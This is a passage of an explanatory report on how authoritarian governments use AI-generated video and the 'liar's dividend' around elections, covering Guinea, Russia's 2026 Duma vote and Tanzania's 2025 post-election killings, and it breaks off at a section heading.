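# AI-generated video and imagery in authoritarian elections and state propaganda

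## How authoritarian governments manage elections, and what generated media can add

Governments, ruling parties and their supporters in several authoritarian states now use video, images, audio and text generated by artificial intelligence (AI) around elections. Some of this material shows cheering crowds or an admired leader, some attributes invented statements to opponents, and some helps officials dismiss real footage of fraud or violence. The documented cases date from 2023 to 2026 and come from Russia, Tanzania, Uganda, Cameroon, Burkina Faso, Venezuela, Rwanda, Bangladesh and Hungary. No confirmed case so far involves a government presenting generated footage as proof of a vote count.

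The usual setting is an electoral authoritarian regime, a government that holds multiparty elections but tilts or controls them so that it is unlikely to lose power. In *The Menu of Manipulation*, the political scientist Andreas Schedler (2002) wrote that the rulers of such states want the legitimacy of elections without the uncertainty. Such regimes are now the most common type in the world. In *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, of which 35 are closed and 57 are electoral. The electoral autocracies are home to 3.8 billion people, or 46% of the world's population.

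### Why hold an election at all

An election is a short-term risk for a ruler who has no intention of leaving. Statistical models in Good Authority's *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* put the risk of regime breakdown in an election year at about five times the risk two to five years after a vote. Yet over 80% of authoritarian regimes hold legislative or executive elections, according to a 2012 estimate cited in *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections* (Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen, 2024). Most scholars now explain this by the benefits rulers gain from elections once they have survived them.

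The most familiar explanation for why authoritarian governments hold elections is legitimacy. Gandhi and Lust-Okar (2009), in *Elections Under Authoritarianism*, review work arguing that governments can use even a manipulated vote to signal to audiences at home and abroad that the regime rests on popular will, or is moving in that direction. Foreign audiences matter most when a government needs something from them. *The Strategic Origins of Electoral Authoritarianism* (2017), which covers 1946 to 2010, found that autocracies without elections were more likely to introduce multiparty voting if they were more dependent on democracies.

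Elections also produce information. District results show a ruler where his support lies and where the opposition is strong, so he can direct spending, favours or intimidation accordingly. They also show which local officials are competent and loyal enough to deliver votes. Elections discipline the elite as well, because its members have to work for their seats, and a crushing victory shows potential defectors that the opposition has nothing to offer. A ruler can also divide rival parties by admitting some and banning others, which gives the admitted ones a stake in the system and a reason to keep their distance from the rest.

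One difficulty with this account is that the ruler isn't the only person who learns from the result. Generals and citizens see it too, and a poor showing reveals to all of them at once that he is vulnerable. Leventoğlu and colleagues address this problem in a formal model of a dictator, other elites and citizens. They distinguish the dictator's *strength*, or his capacity to coerce, from his *popularity*, or how satisfied citizens are with his rule. He knows his own strength better than anyone else does, but information about his popularity is scattered among millions of people, and even a flawed election reveals some of it. They also distinguish the true state of affairs from what everyone commonly believes about it. Under these assumptions, a strong but unpopular dictator holds the election, learns how unpopular he is, keeps that knowledge to himself and uses fraud to stay in office.

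The model is an idealisation and is illustrated with six countries rather than tested statistically. Gandhi and Lust-Okar caution more generally that much of the theory rests on a few cases, chiefly Mexico, China and Egypt, and that it is a mistake to infer why a ruler introduced elections from the benefits he later drew from them. Still, the distinction between real and apparent popularity is useful here, because a ruler who is less popular than he claims has a reason to manage what people see of the vote as well as the vote itself.

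### The ordinary tools

Schedler sets out the means of control as breaks in a chain. Democratic choice depends on seven conditions, from the power of the offices at stake to the winner's ability to take up his post, and a serious breach of any one of them makes the whole election undemocratic. He compares this to multiplication by zero. Rulers can:

- ban parties, disqualify candidates, or split the opposition by bribery and harassment;
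- restrict speech and assembly, and keep rivals off the air and short of money;
- remove groups of people from the electorate, by law or in practice;
- intimidate voters or buy their votes;
- falsify the count, or write electoral rules that achieve much the same thing;
- strip elected offices of real power, or stop the winner from taking office.

Control of information is the most widespread of these. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues classify as becoming more autocratic, 32 have increased media censorship. Since Schedler wrote, governments have also learned to block the internet. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, counts 12 election-related shutdowns in eight countries in 2025, including blocks on individual platforms as well as full blackouts.

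A government doesn't need to use every item on the list. *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box*, a book on how autocrats design elections, raises the possibility that some relatively clean elections are strategic, because a ruler certain of a large win has less need to cheat.

### Guinea, December 2025

Guinea's presidential election of 28 December 2025 combined most of these tools. General Mamady Doumbouya had seized power in a coup in September 2021 and promised not to run for office. In September 2025 a referendum approved a new constitution that lifted a ban on candidates from the junta, lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven, and introduced a residency requirement for candidates. CIVICUS Monitor's *Military junta leader elected president amid enforced disappearances, suspension of opposition parties* (2026) notes that the residency requirement in effect excluded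 opposition politicians in exile. Cellou Dalein Diallo, a former prime minister and the best-known opposition leader, was one of them.

The government also acted against opponents who had stayed, suspending three major opposition parties for three months in August 2025. CIVICUS Lens reports in *Guinea* that two more prominent politicians were excluded from the race on technical grounds, and that a court had already sentenced the opposition leader Aliou Bah to five years in prison for allegedly insulting Doumbouya. The authorities had banned all protests since 2022. Armed men abducted activists, journalists and their relatives, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said such tactics were meant to intimidate the opposition and deter voters from mobilising.

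Few independent journalists were left to report any of this. Most independent outlets had closed in 2024, when the authorities revoked their licences. Six days before the vote, the media regulator suspended the television channel Africa 24. Access to Facebook was restricted at about the same time, according to EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society. The restrictions continued while the country waited for final results. BBC's *Guinea restricts social media sites as junta chief takes election lead* (2025) cites measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks, which found TikTok, YouTube and Facebook disrupted on two key providers' networks, Orange and MTN. Social media has since been blocked at least twice more. AFP's *Social media blackout lifted in Guinea* (2026) describes an episode in April 2026, and Xynou (2026), in *Guinea blocked Facebook, TikTok, and YouTube*, found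 network evidence of another from late July.

The government also controlled the count. In June 2025 it had created a General Directorate of Elections under the minister for territorial administration, abandoning earlier attempts at an independent body. Two losing candidates complained that officials had kept their agents out of counting centres and that there had been ballot stuffing in some districts. CDD West Africa's *Guinea's 2025 Election* records both allegations but no ruling on them.

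The directorate gave Doumbouya 86.7% of the vote on an official turnout of 80.9%, and International IDEA's *Coup leader wins presidential election after barring key opponents* (2025) reports the same figures. His nearest rival, the former minister Abdoulaye Yéro Baldé, received 6.51%, according to *Guinea junta leader declared winner of presidential election* (Sobhan, 2025). Observers from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc that had imposed sanctions after the coup, called the vote peaceful and orderly but noted the absence of major opposition leaders. The African Union's mission went further and described the environment as credible, and both assessments suited a government that wanted recognition abroad.

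None of these steps needs AI. All of them fit into Schedler's 2002 list except the blocking of social media, which predates the current generation of AI models. A government that chooses its opponents, silences the press and has one of its own ministries count the votes can announce whatever percentage it likes. It is therefore easy to credit generated media with election results that older methods already guarantee.

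The old methods provide little visible evidence for the turnout figure. With about 6.8 million people registered, 80.9% means some 5.5 million voters. Opposition groups, which had called for a boycott, disputed this, and CDD West Africa relays the observation of Reuters journalists that turnout in parts of the capital was "tepid". Outsiders had little means of settling the matter. A ministry can publish a number more easily than it can produce the queues to match, but pictures of queues can now be generated with little effort.

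### Generated media, edited video and deepfakes

*Generated media* means video, images, audio or text produced wholly or largely by an AI model. *Edited video* is real footage that someone has cut, joined or altered without a generative model. A *deepfake* is generated media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

News reports often use "deepfake" for all three. A generated crowd of people who do not exist is not a deepfake, because it does not misrepresent an identifiable person. A genuine clip of a candidate, cut to remove the word "not", is edited video, even if it affects the candidate's reputation in the same way a deepfake would. An old clip of a real rally with a false date in the caption is neither generated nor edited, so software that looks for traces of AI will find none.

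Before generative models, faking a convincing scene of a busy polling station required people, a location and a camera, or an effects studio, and anyone involved might reveal the fake. Video generators removed most of these requirements. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2, released that September, turned a written description into a short clip with matching speech and background sound. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 followed in early 2026. One person could now make a street interview with an invented voter in minutes, for a few dollars or less, then make twenty more with different faces and languages. The clips were short and often contained small errors, but people scrolling on a phone see most videos briefly and on a small screen.

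Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) argue in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI systems do not originate authoritarian practices but can extend their reach, reduce their cost and obscure who is accountable for them. Their six case studies cover systems for surveillance, policing and targeting rather than propaganda, so the argument applies to video only by analogy, though the analogy is reasonable for cost. But a generated clip cannot disqualify a candidate or alter a tally sheet. In Schedler's chain, it acts mainly on the link where voters form their preferences, and afterwards on what people believe about the count.

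### Three uses, and three questions to ask of each case

The first use is to display support that may not exist. Generated crowds, grateful citizens and foreign admirers can make a leader look more popular than he is, or a claimed turnout look plausible. This serves the same purpose as a lopsided official result. Some scholars also treat such displays as signals of strength, which can work even if people don't believe them.

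Generated media can also fabricate opponents' words or actions. Deepfakes matter most for this purpose, such as a false recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race or insulting a religious group. They are most useful where the opposition has a real chance of winning, or at least a real following. The government in Guinea had less to gain from them because the main opponents were not on the ballot.

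The third use is to cast doubt on real evidence. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, an official can dismiss a genuine video of ballot stuffing as AI-generated, without having to generate anything himself. Scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. The same material can serve more than one of these purposes, and a government may well pursue all of them in the same campaign.

Cases that look alike on screen can reveal very different things about a government, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

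A state body, the ruling party, an allied group or unidentified supporters may post AI-generated media. A video on a ministry's own account is an act of the government. The same video on an anonymous TikTok page may come from an enthusiast, a paid contractor or someone who earns money from views, and flattery of the president is not enough to tell which. The person who posted a clip may also not have made it.

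A party that labels its video as AI-generated is making fairly open propaganda, closer to a cartoon than to a forged document. The label offers only partial protection, however, because other users can crop it out or repost the clip without it.

A generated clip might make a claim about the vote, such as that turnout was high, that an opponent had withdrawn, or that footage of fraud was false. Much generated material makes no such claim. A song praising a president, with a generated singer and stadium, may help him at the next election, but it is not evidence that anyone falsified the last one.

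## Russia, 2026: officials show fake voting videos to warn against footage of fraud

Russia elected a new State Duma, the lower house of its parliament, on 18–20 September 2026. Around the vote, a Kremlin-supervised organisation and the country's chief election official both showed the public AI-generated videos of absurd voters, including a film star, a rapper and two aliens. They used the videos to warn Russians that footage of electoral fraud might also be AI-generated, and did not pretend that the videos were real. Officials usually dismiss an embarrassing video after it appears, but here they warned the public in advance.

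### Four days of warnings

The best-documented clip appeared on Voyna s Feykami ("War on Fakes"), a Telegram channel. Meduza, an independent Russian outlet based abroad, described it in *A six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio and the creature from Ridley Scott’s ‘Alien’* (2026). DiCaprio, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and the creature from *Alien* drop ballots into a box while a narrator warns that videos of apparent violations may be AI-generated. The post urged readers not to believe everything they saw online and to rely "only on official sources" for election news. By the time Meduza published its report on 16 September, the clip had more than 100,000 views and several other channels had shared it.

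The clip is technically a deepfake, since DiCaprio and Ronaldo are real people. But it hardly needs a label, because the sixth finger and the alien make the joke obvious and the narration is about AI fakes.

On 17 September Ella Pamfilova, who chairs the Central Election Commission, said intruders could use AI to alter the live stream from a polling station so that a person there appeared to be doing something else. Mamrov (2026) quotes her in *В ЦИК рассказали, как аферисты подменяют трансляции с избирательного участка*, a report for the state broadcaster's news site Vesti. She said the commission had encountered substituted images and video in earlier elections and that the technology had reached a new level in 2026. In Mamrov's account, she gave no example of an altered stream. Late that evening the state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Памфилова запустила видеостену для трансляции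 с избирательных участков* (2026) that she had switched on a video wall to display streams from polling stations during the vote.

Pamfilova returned to the subject at a briefing on 19 September, the second day of voting. She played an AI-generated video of the American rapper Kanye West voting in the Duma election, along with an alien and a pensioner with a hippopotamus. She called the production of deepfakes a real danger but dismissed the clip as "pure virtual" rubbish, according to *Памфилова оценила ролик с "голосующим" на выборах в Госдуму Канье Уэстом* (Ananeva, 2026). The article does not name the clip's creator.

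The same day, Pamfilova described a joke deepfake made by the St Petersburg election commission and starring its chairman. *Памфилова рассказала о шуточном дипфейке с главой избиркома Петербурга* (Ananeva, 2026) reports that it was meant to show how someone might manipulate the public. Pamfilova added that deepfakes were already appearing during the vote and that she expected more. Of the three generated clips that can be described in any detail, an election commission made one and a Kremlin-supervised organisation posted another.

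### Who runs Voyna s Feykami

The channel belongs to Dialog, formally an autonomous nonprofit organisation. The Moscow authorities founded it in 2019 as an online centre for "citizen feedback", but its actual task was political advertising before the vote on amendments to Russia's constitution, according to the investigative outlet Proekt, cited by Meduza. During the pandemic Dialog handled public information about the coronavirus, and after Russia criminalised spreading false information about the virus, Dialog's staff began searching for such material. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they ran communications for the Defence Ministry, invented stories about Ukraine and launched Voyna s Feykami.

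A 2023 joint investigation by Meduza, IStories and The Bell found that Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff in the Presidential Administration, oversees Dialog on the Kremlin's behalf. The evidence for his personal involvement comes from unnamed sources, who also said that he visited Dialog's office to celebrate the result of the constitutional vote. This does not prove that he ordered or approved the DiCaprio clip. But Kiriyenko also heads the Kremlin's political bloc, which set targets for turnout and the ruling party's share of the vote in 2026, so he was responsible for delivering the result while overseeing the organisation that warned people against evidence of fraud.

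The investigators also obtained Dialog's internal guidelines for "debunking fake news". Under these guidelines, staff who have no grounds for refuting a story should attack the publisher's credibility, note the lack of pictures or footage, or hint at who stands to gain. The 2026 campaign uses the opposite argument about footage, that a video is suspect because AI may have made it. With both arguments, officials can cast doubt on any report of fraud from an ordinary voter, whether or not it includes video.

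Voyna s Feykami has a record of false denials about the war. It blamed Ukrainian air defences and a gas explosion after a Russian missile hit an apartment building in Dnipro, killing 46 people. It also described a pizzeria in Kramatorsk, where a strike killed 12 people, as a deployment site for foreign mercenaries.

### The fakes that officials reported

If officials' accounts are accurate, faked election material did circulate. The most specific account comes from the occupied part of Ukraine's Kherson region, where Russia held early voting. In RT's *В Херсонской области пытались с помощью ИИ помешать досрочному голосованию* (2026), the head of the occupation election commission, Marina Zakharova, says that "the enemy" spread videos made from cut-up interviews with the voices replaced. She also reports a false claim that men would have to show a military ID as well as a passport at polling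 stations. That rumour could keep men of fighting age at home, and Ukraine had an obvious motive to disrupt a Russian vote on its own territory.

Ananeva's article also links to an 18 September notice about a fake appeal for people to come to the military enlistment office for the election. Vedomosti's *Памфилова предупредила о дипфейках во время выборов* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about forged letters demanding that recipients stop preparing for the vote. Pamfilova spoke of more than 300,000 fake statements intended to discredit the election, a figure that RT repeats without explaining how it was calculated.

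All of these accounts come from officials or from media reporting their warnings, and none has independent confirmation. They describe false voting rules, forged paperwork and scares about conscription. None of the fakes described in detail purported to show ballot stuffing, the subject of the DiCaprio clip. Even if accurate, the accounts support a warning against bogus instructions to voters much better than one against footage of fraud.

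### The result, and the evidence of fraud

Preliminary official results gave the ruling party, United Russia, 58% of the party-list vote and 355 of 450 seats, up from 324 in 2021, according to *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* (Khairutdinov, 2026), an analysis for the investigative outlet IStories. The Communists came second with 14%. *United Russia Wins Record State Duma Majority* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that the commission confirmed a record number of seats for the party on 25 September.

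The authorities had already removed most of the uncertainty about the result. The Supreme Court barred Yabloko, the only anti-war party, a month and a half before the vote. Twelve of its members face criminal charges, and its deputy chairman, Lev Shlosberg, received an 11-year prison sentence.

Official turnout was 59.32%, the highest since 2011. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma election delivered record turnout and a landslide* (2026) describes a system of "corporate mobilisation", in which state corporations and publicly funded institutions appointed mid-level staff to check that small groups of colleagues had voted. Teachers in Yakutsk had to report on their pupils' parents as well, with updates every two hours. A strategist who works with the Kremlin's political bloc told Meduza that the turnout record came about "through very dirty means" and that United Russia's result could have looked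 more believable.

Most of the evidence of outright falsification is statistical. IStories and Novaya Gazeta Europe both used a method that the physicist Sergey Shpilkin developed for Russian elections. It assumes that a party's share of the vote should not depend on turnout. Ballot stuffing links the two, because each added ballot raises both turnout and the favoured party's share. For example, if 300 of a polling station's 1,000 registered voters turn out and 105 of them choose United Russia, turnout is 30% and the party's share is 35%. Adding 300 ballots for the party raises turnout to 60% and its share to 67.5%. On a graph of all stations, those without stuffing form a cluster, and those with stuffing spread away from it towards high turnout and high support.

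Khairutdinov found the honest cloud at around 35% for United Russia, with most stations in the tail. Taking stations with turnout of 20–29% as the honest baseline, IStories estimated that 18.4 million of the party's 30 million paper votes may have been false. The calculation used 94% of the count. It left out electronic votes in 32 regions and all of Moscow, where about 80% of votes were electronic and officials published no breakdown by polling station. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated the party's honest share at about 34%. Both newsrooms applied the same method to the same official data, so their agreement shows that the arithmetic is sound, but the two estimates are not independent tests.

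The method could underestimate or overestimate fraud. Meduza's *Russian state officials say ruling party United Russia won 58%* (2026) explains that it cannot detect votes that officials transfer from one party to another, or results they invent. It also needs a substantial number of honest polling stations, and Leonid Volkov of the opposition Anti-Corruption Foundation argues that by 2026 Russia no longer had a clear core of them. But pressure on state employees also raises turnout and United Russia's share together, so some of the 18 million may be ballots that real people cast under threat, which is a serious abuse but not fabrication. The gap between 35% and 58% is wide enough to suggest manipulation on a very large scale, though the exact figure is less certain.

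The evidence also includes documents. The analyst Ivan Shukshin said that officials in Moscow were rewriting tally sheets "on a large scale". Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) gives his example of polling station No. 2700, where the original sheet showed United Russia with 21.5%. He said a member of the election commission had to "fight" to obtain that sheet.

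The statistical estimates use figures that the Central Election Commission itself published and don't depend on any AI model, so doubts about video don't weaken this part of the case.

### Cameras without a public

Video still mattered because it can show a named official breaking the law at a particular polling station. According to Khairutdinov, officials limited who could film by keeping observers out of polling stations and forbidding some from recording, and there were reports of beatings and detentions. He cites a Radio Svoboda report that more than 1,300 Yabloko and Communist observers were turned away.

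In July the state planned to equip more than 88,000 election commission premises with cameras, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Более 88 тысяч помещений оснастят камерами в единый день голосования* (2026). From 2012 anyone could watch polling stations online, but the Central Election Commission ended open access before the 2021 Duma election. In 2026 the Tyumen region sent its streams to a portal for commission members and observers, according to NewsProm.Ru's *"Ростелеком" подготовил систему видеонаблюдения за выборами в Тюменской области* (2026). St Petersburg offered candidates, parties and the media a viewing centre. Piter TV's *За выборами в Петербурге будут следить 3,5 тысячи камер* describes the city's 3,500 cameras as a means of preventing provocations and the spread of fakes.

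That description is hard to reconcile with Pamfilova's warning that an intruder could falsify a stream as it went out. Both could be true, but only if someone can check a disputed stream against an original. In Tyumen, the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom recorded originals to its own servers and to memory cards inside the cameras. A voter who saw a leaked clip of ballot stuffing had no access to either, so if officials called the clip a fake, only they would have the recordings that could prove them wrong.

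### Footage that officials accepted

In at least one case, officials used a recording to confirm fraud. Someone added ballots to a box at polling station No. 1138 in Perovo, a village in Crimea, after the station closed on 18 September. The head of the Crimean commission, Mikhail Malyshev, said that a check of the video had confirmed the stuffing and that the commission would void the whole box, according to Life.ru's *Избирком Крыма зафиксировал одну попытку вброса бюллетеней на выборах в ГД* (2026). The pro-government site illustrated the story with a ChatGPT-generated picture of the stuffing, labelled as such in the caption.

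Pamfilova acknowledged two cases nationwide, this one and another in the republic of Mari El. In RT's *Памфилова сообщила о двух случаях вброса бюллетеней на выборах* (2026), she says that the commissions annulled the ballots and removed the people responsible.

She responded differently to an incident in Syktyvkar, in the Komi republic, where about 50 ballots already marked for one party turned up at a polling station. News of it spread on social media on the evening of 18 September. Life.ru reports that Pamfilova wanted to know whether it was deliberate or a "provocation", and that police took the ballots as evidence. She questioned who was behind the ballots but did not dispute that they existed, and she did not mention AI.

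No report so far documents a Russian official dismissing a particular genuine video from this election as AI-generated, so the warnings are evidence only of preparation for denial. Tanzanian officials, by contrast, did deny footage after their country's 2025 election. The Russian warnings may have been a precaution that proved unnecessary. They may also have worked without a formal denial, if people who saw a clip dismissed it themselves or decided not to share it, but there is no evidence of whether this happened.

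### How the liar's dividend works

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (*California Law Review*, 2019) for the advantage liars gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. They argued that this advantage grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so public education campaigns can help liars as well as voters.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance of serious fraud. If fraud takes place, the chance that it produces a real clip is g = 0.8. Whether or not there was fraud, the chance that someone circulates a convincing fake clip is f. The voter cannot tell real clips from fake ones.

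If there was no fraud, any clip must be a fake:

P(clip | no fraud) = f

If there was fraud, the voter sees a clip unless the real one and the fake one both fail to appear:

P(clip | fraud) = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − f)

With f = 0.02, the chance of seeing a clip is 0.02 if there was no fraud and 0.804 if there was. A clip is therefore about 40 times as likely if there was fraud, and seeing one raises belief in fraud to (0.2 × 0.804) / (0.2 × 0.804 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 91%. With f = 0.5, the chances are 0.5 and 0.9, so a clip is only 1.8 times as likely if there was fraud, and belief rises to 31%.

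| Chance of a convincing fake, as the voter sees it (f) | Belief in fraud after seeing a clip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 20% |

The clip is the same in every row, and only the voter's estimate of how common fakes are changes. A government can therefore gain by talking about fakes even if nobody makes any. This works even if the voter distrusts the government, as long as the voter accepts that forgery is easy and that somebody has a motive for it.

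Restrictions on filming strengthen the effect. If they cut g from 0.8 to 0.2 while f stays at 0.5, a clip raises belief in fraud only from 20% to 23%. But the restrictions also make a lack of footage less reassuring, which is a drawback for the government. When filming is easy, a voter who sees no clip can reasonably lower the estimate of fraud from 20% to about 5%. A voter who knows that officials stopped observers from recording can lower it only to 17%.

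The dividend also depends on the viewer's prior beliefs. Someone who already put the chance of fraud at 80% would still be at 88% after seeing a clip with f = 0.5. The warning helps the government most among people who had been inclined to trust the result.

This deliberately simple model considers only whether a clip appears, but viewers can also consider the polling station number, the faces and witnesses' accounts. Several clips are also stronger evidence than one. With f = 0.5, three clips from unconnected sources would raise the original voter's estimate from 20% to 59%, provided the chances of a fake were independent. An organised forger could produce all three, which is one reason for officials to stress a single enemy behind the fakes. If fakes really are common, a high f is correct, and the voter is misled only when officials make forgery seem more common than it is.

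### What experiments have found

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the dividend in *The Liar's Dividend*, which the *American Political Science Review* published online in 2024. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians. The researchers varied the politician's supposed response, which was either a false claim that the story was misinformation, an apology or silence. Participants then said how much they supported him.

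The false claims took two forms. One appealed to uncertainty, with statements that nobody can know what is true when fake news and deepfakes are everywhere. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Both raised support for the politician, including among people outside his party, and worked better than an apology or silence. They were effective against written reports but largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

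The Voyna s Feykami post used something close to the first approach when it urged readers not to believe everything they saw online. It also used a little of the second when it warned that "pressure on Russians" would mount as the vote got closer.

The result for video matters most for Russia, and it is somewhat reassuring for people who film fraud. In terms of the calculation above, participants may have assigned a low f to video and a higher one to text, since text has always been easy to invent. If so, the protection should weaken as convincing fake video becomes common. The paper came out more than a year before generators such as Veo 3, so its experiments cannot settle how well a denial would work in 2026.

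The participants were Americans judging a single politician, whom a free press could contradict, while Russian voters were judging an entire election in a country where the state controls most broadcasting. That control might make official denials more effective, because fewer people hear them challenged, or less effective, because many people already discount what officials say.

The timing also differs, because the politicians in these experiments responded after the story was out, whereas the Russian warnings came before it. Two survey experiments in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) came closer to that situation. Some participants received a warning about deepfakes before watching political videos. The warning made them more likely to think a video was fake, whether or not it was, and no better at spotting manipulated footage.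 This is the change in f described in the calculation, and it came from a general warning by researchers with no interest in concealing anything.

### Prebunking and blanket distrust

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or technique before they encounter it. Election authorities in democracies also do this, so the Russian clips' early release and use of generated examples aren't enough to make them suspect. Such warnings should be judged by whether they help people tell real material from fake or only make them quicker to reject both.

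Psychologists call the first effect discrimination and the second response bias. A study that measures only how many fakes people reject cannot distinguish them, since a person who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier experiments on games designed to prepare players against fake news, and found that players had mostly become more willing to call any item false. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek et al., 2022) found better results with short videos that each explained a manipulation technique, such as emotional language or scapegoating. In six controlled experiments, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. A field test on YouTube also found a modest improvement in recognition.

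Suppose fakes are common, with f = 0.5, but a good warning teaches the voter to recognise nine out of ten of them without rejecting any real footage. For a clip that passes the check, f is effectively 0.05, and the voter's belief in fraud rises to about 80% instead of 31%. A real warning is unlikely to work that well, but teaching voters to recognise fakes makes real evidence more persuasive, which is the opposite of what blanket distrust does.

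By this standard, the Kherson commission's correction about military IDs was reasonable prebunking, whatever the status of the vote. It identified a specific false claim and gave the actual rule, which voters could check at the polling station. The DiCaprio clip gave viewers no such claim or rule to check. Its only visible clue was a sixth finger, an error typical of older image generators, so a viewer who relied on it would accept a good modern fake. The channel's only advice on checking was to consult official sources, which in a case of alleged ballot stuffing means asking the institution accused of it.

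Pamfilova's commission could have made a more useful offer by promising to release the original recording from any polling station whose footage was disputed, along with the means to verify that nobody had altered it. That would have made forged videos of fraud fairly easy to expose and genuine ones much harder to deny.

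## Tanzania and Uganda: real footage, fake footage and official denial

Russian officials warned about fake footage before they had any particular video to deny. Tanzania's government faced dozens of videos of shootings and dead bodies, which emerged despite an internet blackout after the general election of 29 October 2025. The health ministry called one of the most damaging videos inauthentic, and social media accounts attacked the journalists who had verified it. Officials did not say that AI had been used to fake images until six months later, and they did not name a clip. Uganda voted in January 2026 after similar warnings about AI, and the most important video of alleged fraud there is still hard to assess.

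### Tanzania's election and the blackout

President Samia Suluhu Hassan's two main challengers were not on the ballot. Police detained Tundu Lissu, leader of the main opposition party, Chadema, in April 2025, and he was charged with treason over posts calling for a boycott. The election commission then barred Chadema altogether. In September the authorities also excluded Luhaga Mpina, the candidate of another opposition party, ACT-Wazalendo. On 1 November the commission announced that Hassan had won 97.66% of the valid votes on a turnout of almost 87%, according to the timeline in *Post-Election Violence in Tanzania* (2025) by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British organisation that investigates abuses using publicly available images and data.

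Protests broke out on election day and spread from Dar es Salaam, the largest city, to Arusha, Mwanza and other towns. The government imposed a curfew and cut internet access until at least 3 November. *Tanzania* (Nyeko, 2026), a Human Rights Watch article, reports that police and men in plain clothes killed hundreds of protesters and bystanders. A government-appointed commission counted 518 deaths, but Africanews' *Tanzania opposition rejects commission report into election violence* (2026) cites estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 from Western diplomats and claims of thousands from opposition and religious groups.

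The authorities also tried to stop people from recording or sharing what had happened. They threatened to jail anyone who shared videos of the protests, according to the BBC's *How Tanzania police crushed election protests with lethal force*. A doctor in Dar es Salaam said that men had checked hospital staff's phones for pictures. Many witnesses therefore sent their footage to activists abroad, especially Mange Kimambi, who lives in the United States. The government vowed to arrest her over posts alleging killings, according to AFP's *Tanzania vows to arrest US-based activist over posts alleging killings* (2025).

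This route made the footage harder to verify. Clips appeared days or weeks after the events, often without the metadata showing when they were filmed. The activists also chose what to publish, so CIR warns that less dramatic encounters with police may be underrepresented.

### How investigators verified the footage

CIR collected 185 pieces of digital evidence and precisely located 44 of them. Its analysts compared buildings, road layouts and other landmarks in the footage with satellite and street-level pictures. Once they knew where a clip was filmed, they could work out the time of day from the direction and length of the shadows. One video shows two dead men in a side street beside St Andrew's Anglican Church in Dar es Salaam. CIR concluded that it was filmed between noon and 1 p.m. A second video, shot from a nearby high-rise, appears to show the same bodies at a similar time of day.

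Shadows alone cannot establish the date, because the sun follows nearly the same path twice a year. CIR therefore searched for earlier copies of each clip and compared the footage with local reporting. It kept confirmed dates separate from those claimed only by the uploader. For some videos, it could conclude only that they were probably filmed during the week of the unrest.

The other 141 items were not necessarily fake. An indoor video of at least 28 bodies, supposedly filmed in Arusha, showed no sign or landmark that could confirm the location. CIR could not verify claims that two night-time clips of men apparently shot in the head were from Mwanza. The German broadcaster DW investigated two major incidents in the Mwanza region using other sources, including leaked police files, ballistics reports and survivors' accounts, and found evidence of lethal force against unarmed civilians.

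*‘Oh my God, this is our Tanzania’*, a CNN investigation by Mezzofiore, Madowo and Davey-Attlee published on 21 November 2025, reconstructs two killings in Arusha. It describes a confrontation at 3:27 p.m. on election day between young men and about ten armed police officers. Two minutes later, a bullet hit a pregnant woman in the back as she ran away carrying a stick and a rock. CNN obtained the original recording and checked its location and its metadata, the information a device stores with a file.

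Rob Maher, an audio forensics specialist at Montana State University, then estimated the distance to the gun from the sound. A supersonic bullet produces a sharp crack as it passes the microphone, and the slower boom of the gun arrives afterwards. If the bullet passes close to the microphone, the gap between the two sounds is approximately

Δt = d/c − d/v

where d is the distance to the gun, c the speed of sound and v the bullet's average speed. With illustrative speeds of 340 metres a second for sound and 700 for the bullet, a gap of 0.17 seconds gives a distance of about 112 metres. That was Maher's estimate for the first shooting. For the second, in which a bullet struck a young man in the head a few minutes later, he calculated at least 95 metres. Both distances matched the visible position of the police at the top of the road.

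Such agreement is difficult to fake. A forger could add a plausible crack and boom to a generated clip, but the delay between them would also have to match where police were in footage from other people's phones, on a street whose layout anyone can check. Audio analysts at Earshot, who worked with the BBC, used the same physics to identify the ammunition in other footage. They heard supersonic shock waves, which rubber bullets do not typically produce, and concluded that police had fired live rounds.

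Amnesty International's *Tanzania* (2025) draws on 35 interviews and on 26 videos and six photographs that the organisation verified. A forensic pathologist who reviewed pictures of the injured found "compelling evidence of high velocity gunshot wounds" of a type that military rifles produce. Several of these investigations examined the same clips, including the shooting of the pregnant woman, so they are not fully independent, but the interviews and medical evidence do not depend on those clips.

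Some of CIR's findings also helped the government. CIR confirmed footage of protesters vandalising buildings, starting fires and throwing rocks at police. It found no proof of the widespread claim that foreign troops had joined the crackdown. It saw police and armed men in plain clothes attacking civilians, but no soldiers doing so.

### Disturbed ground at Kondo cemetery

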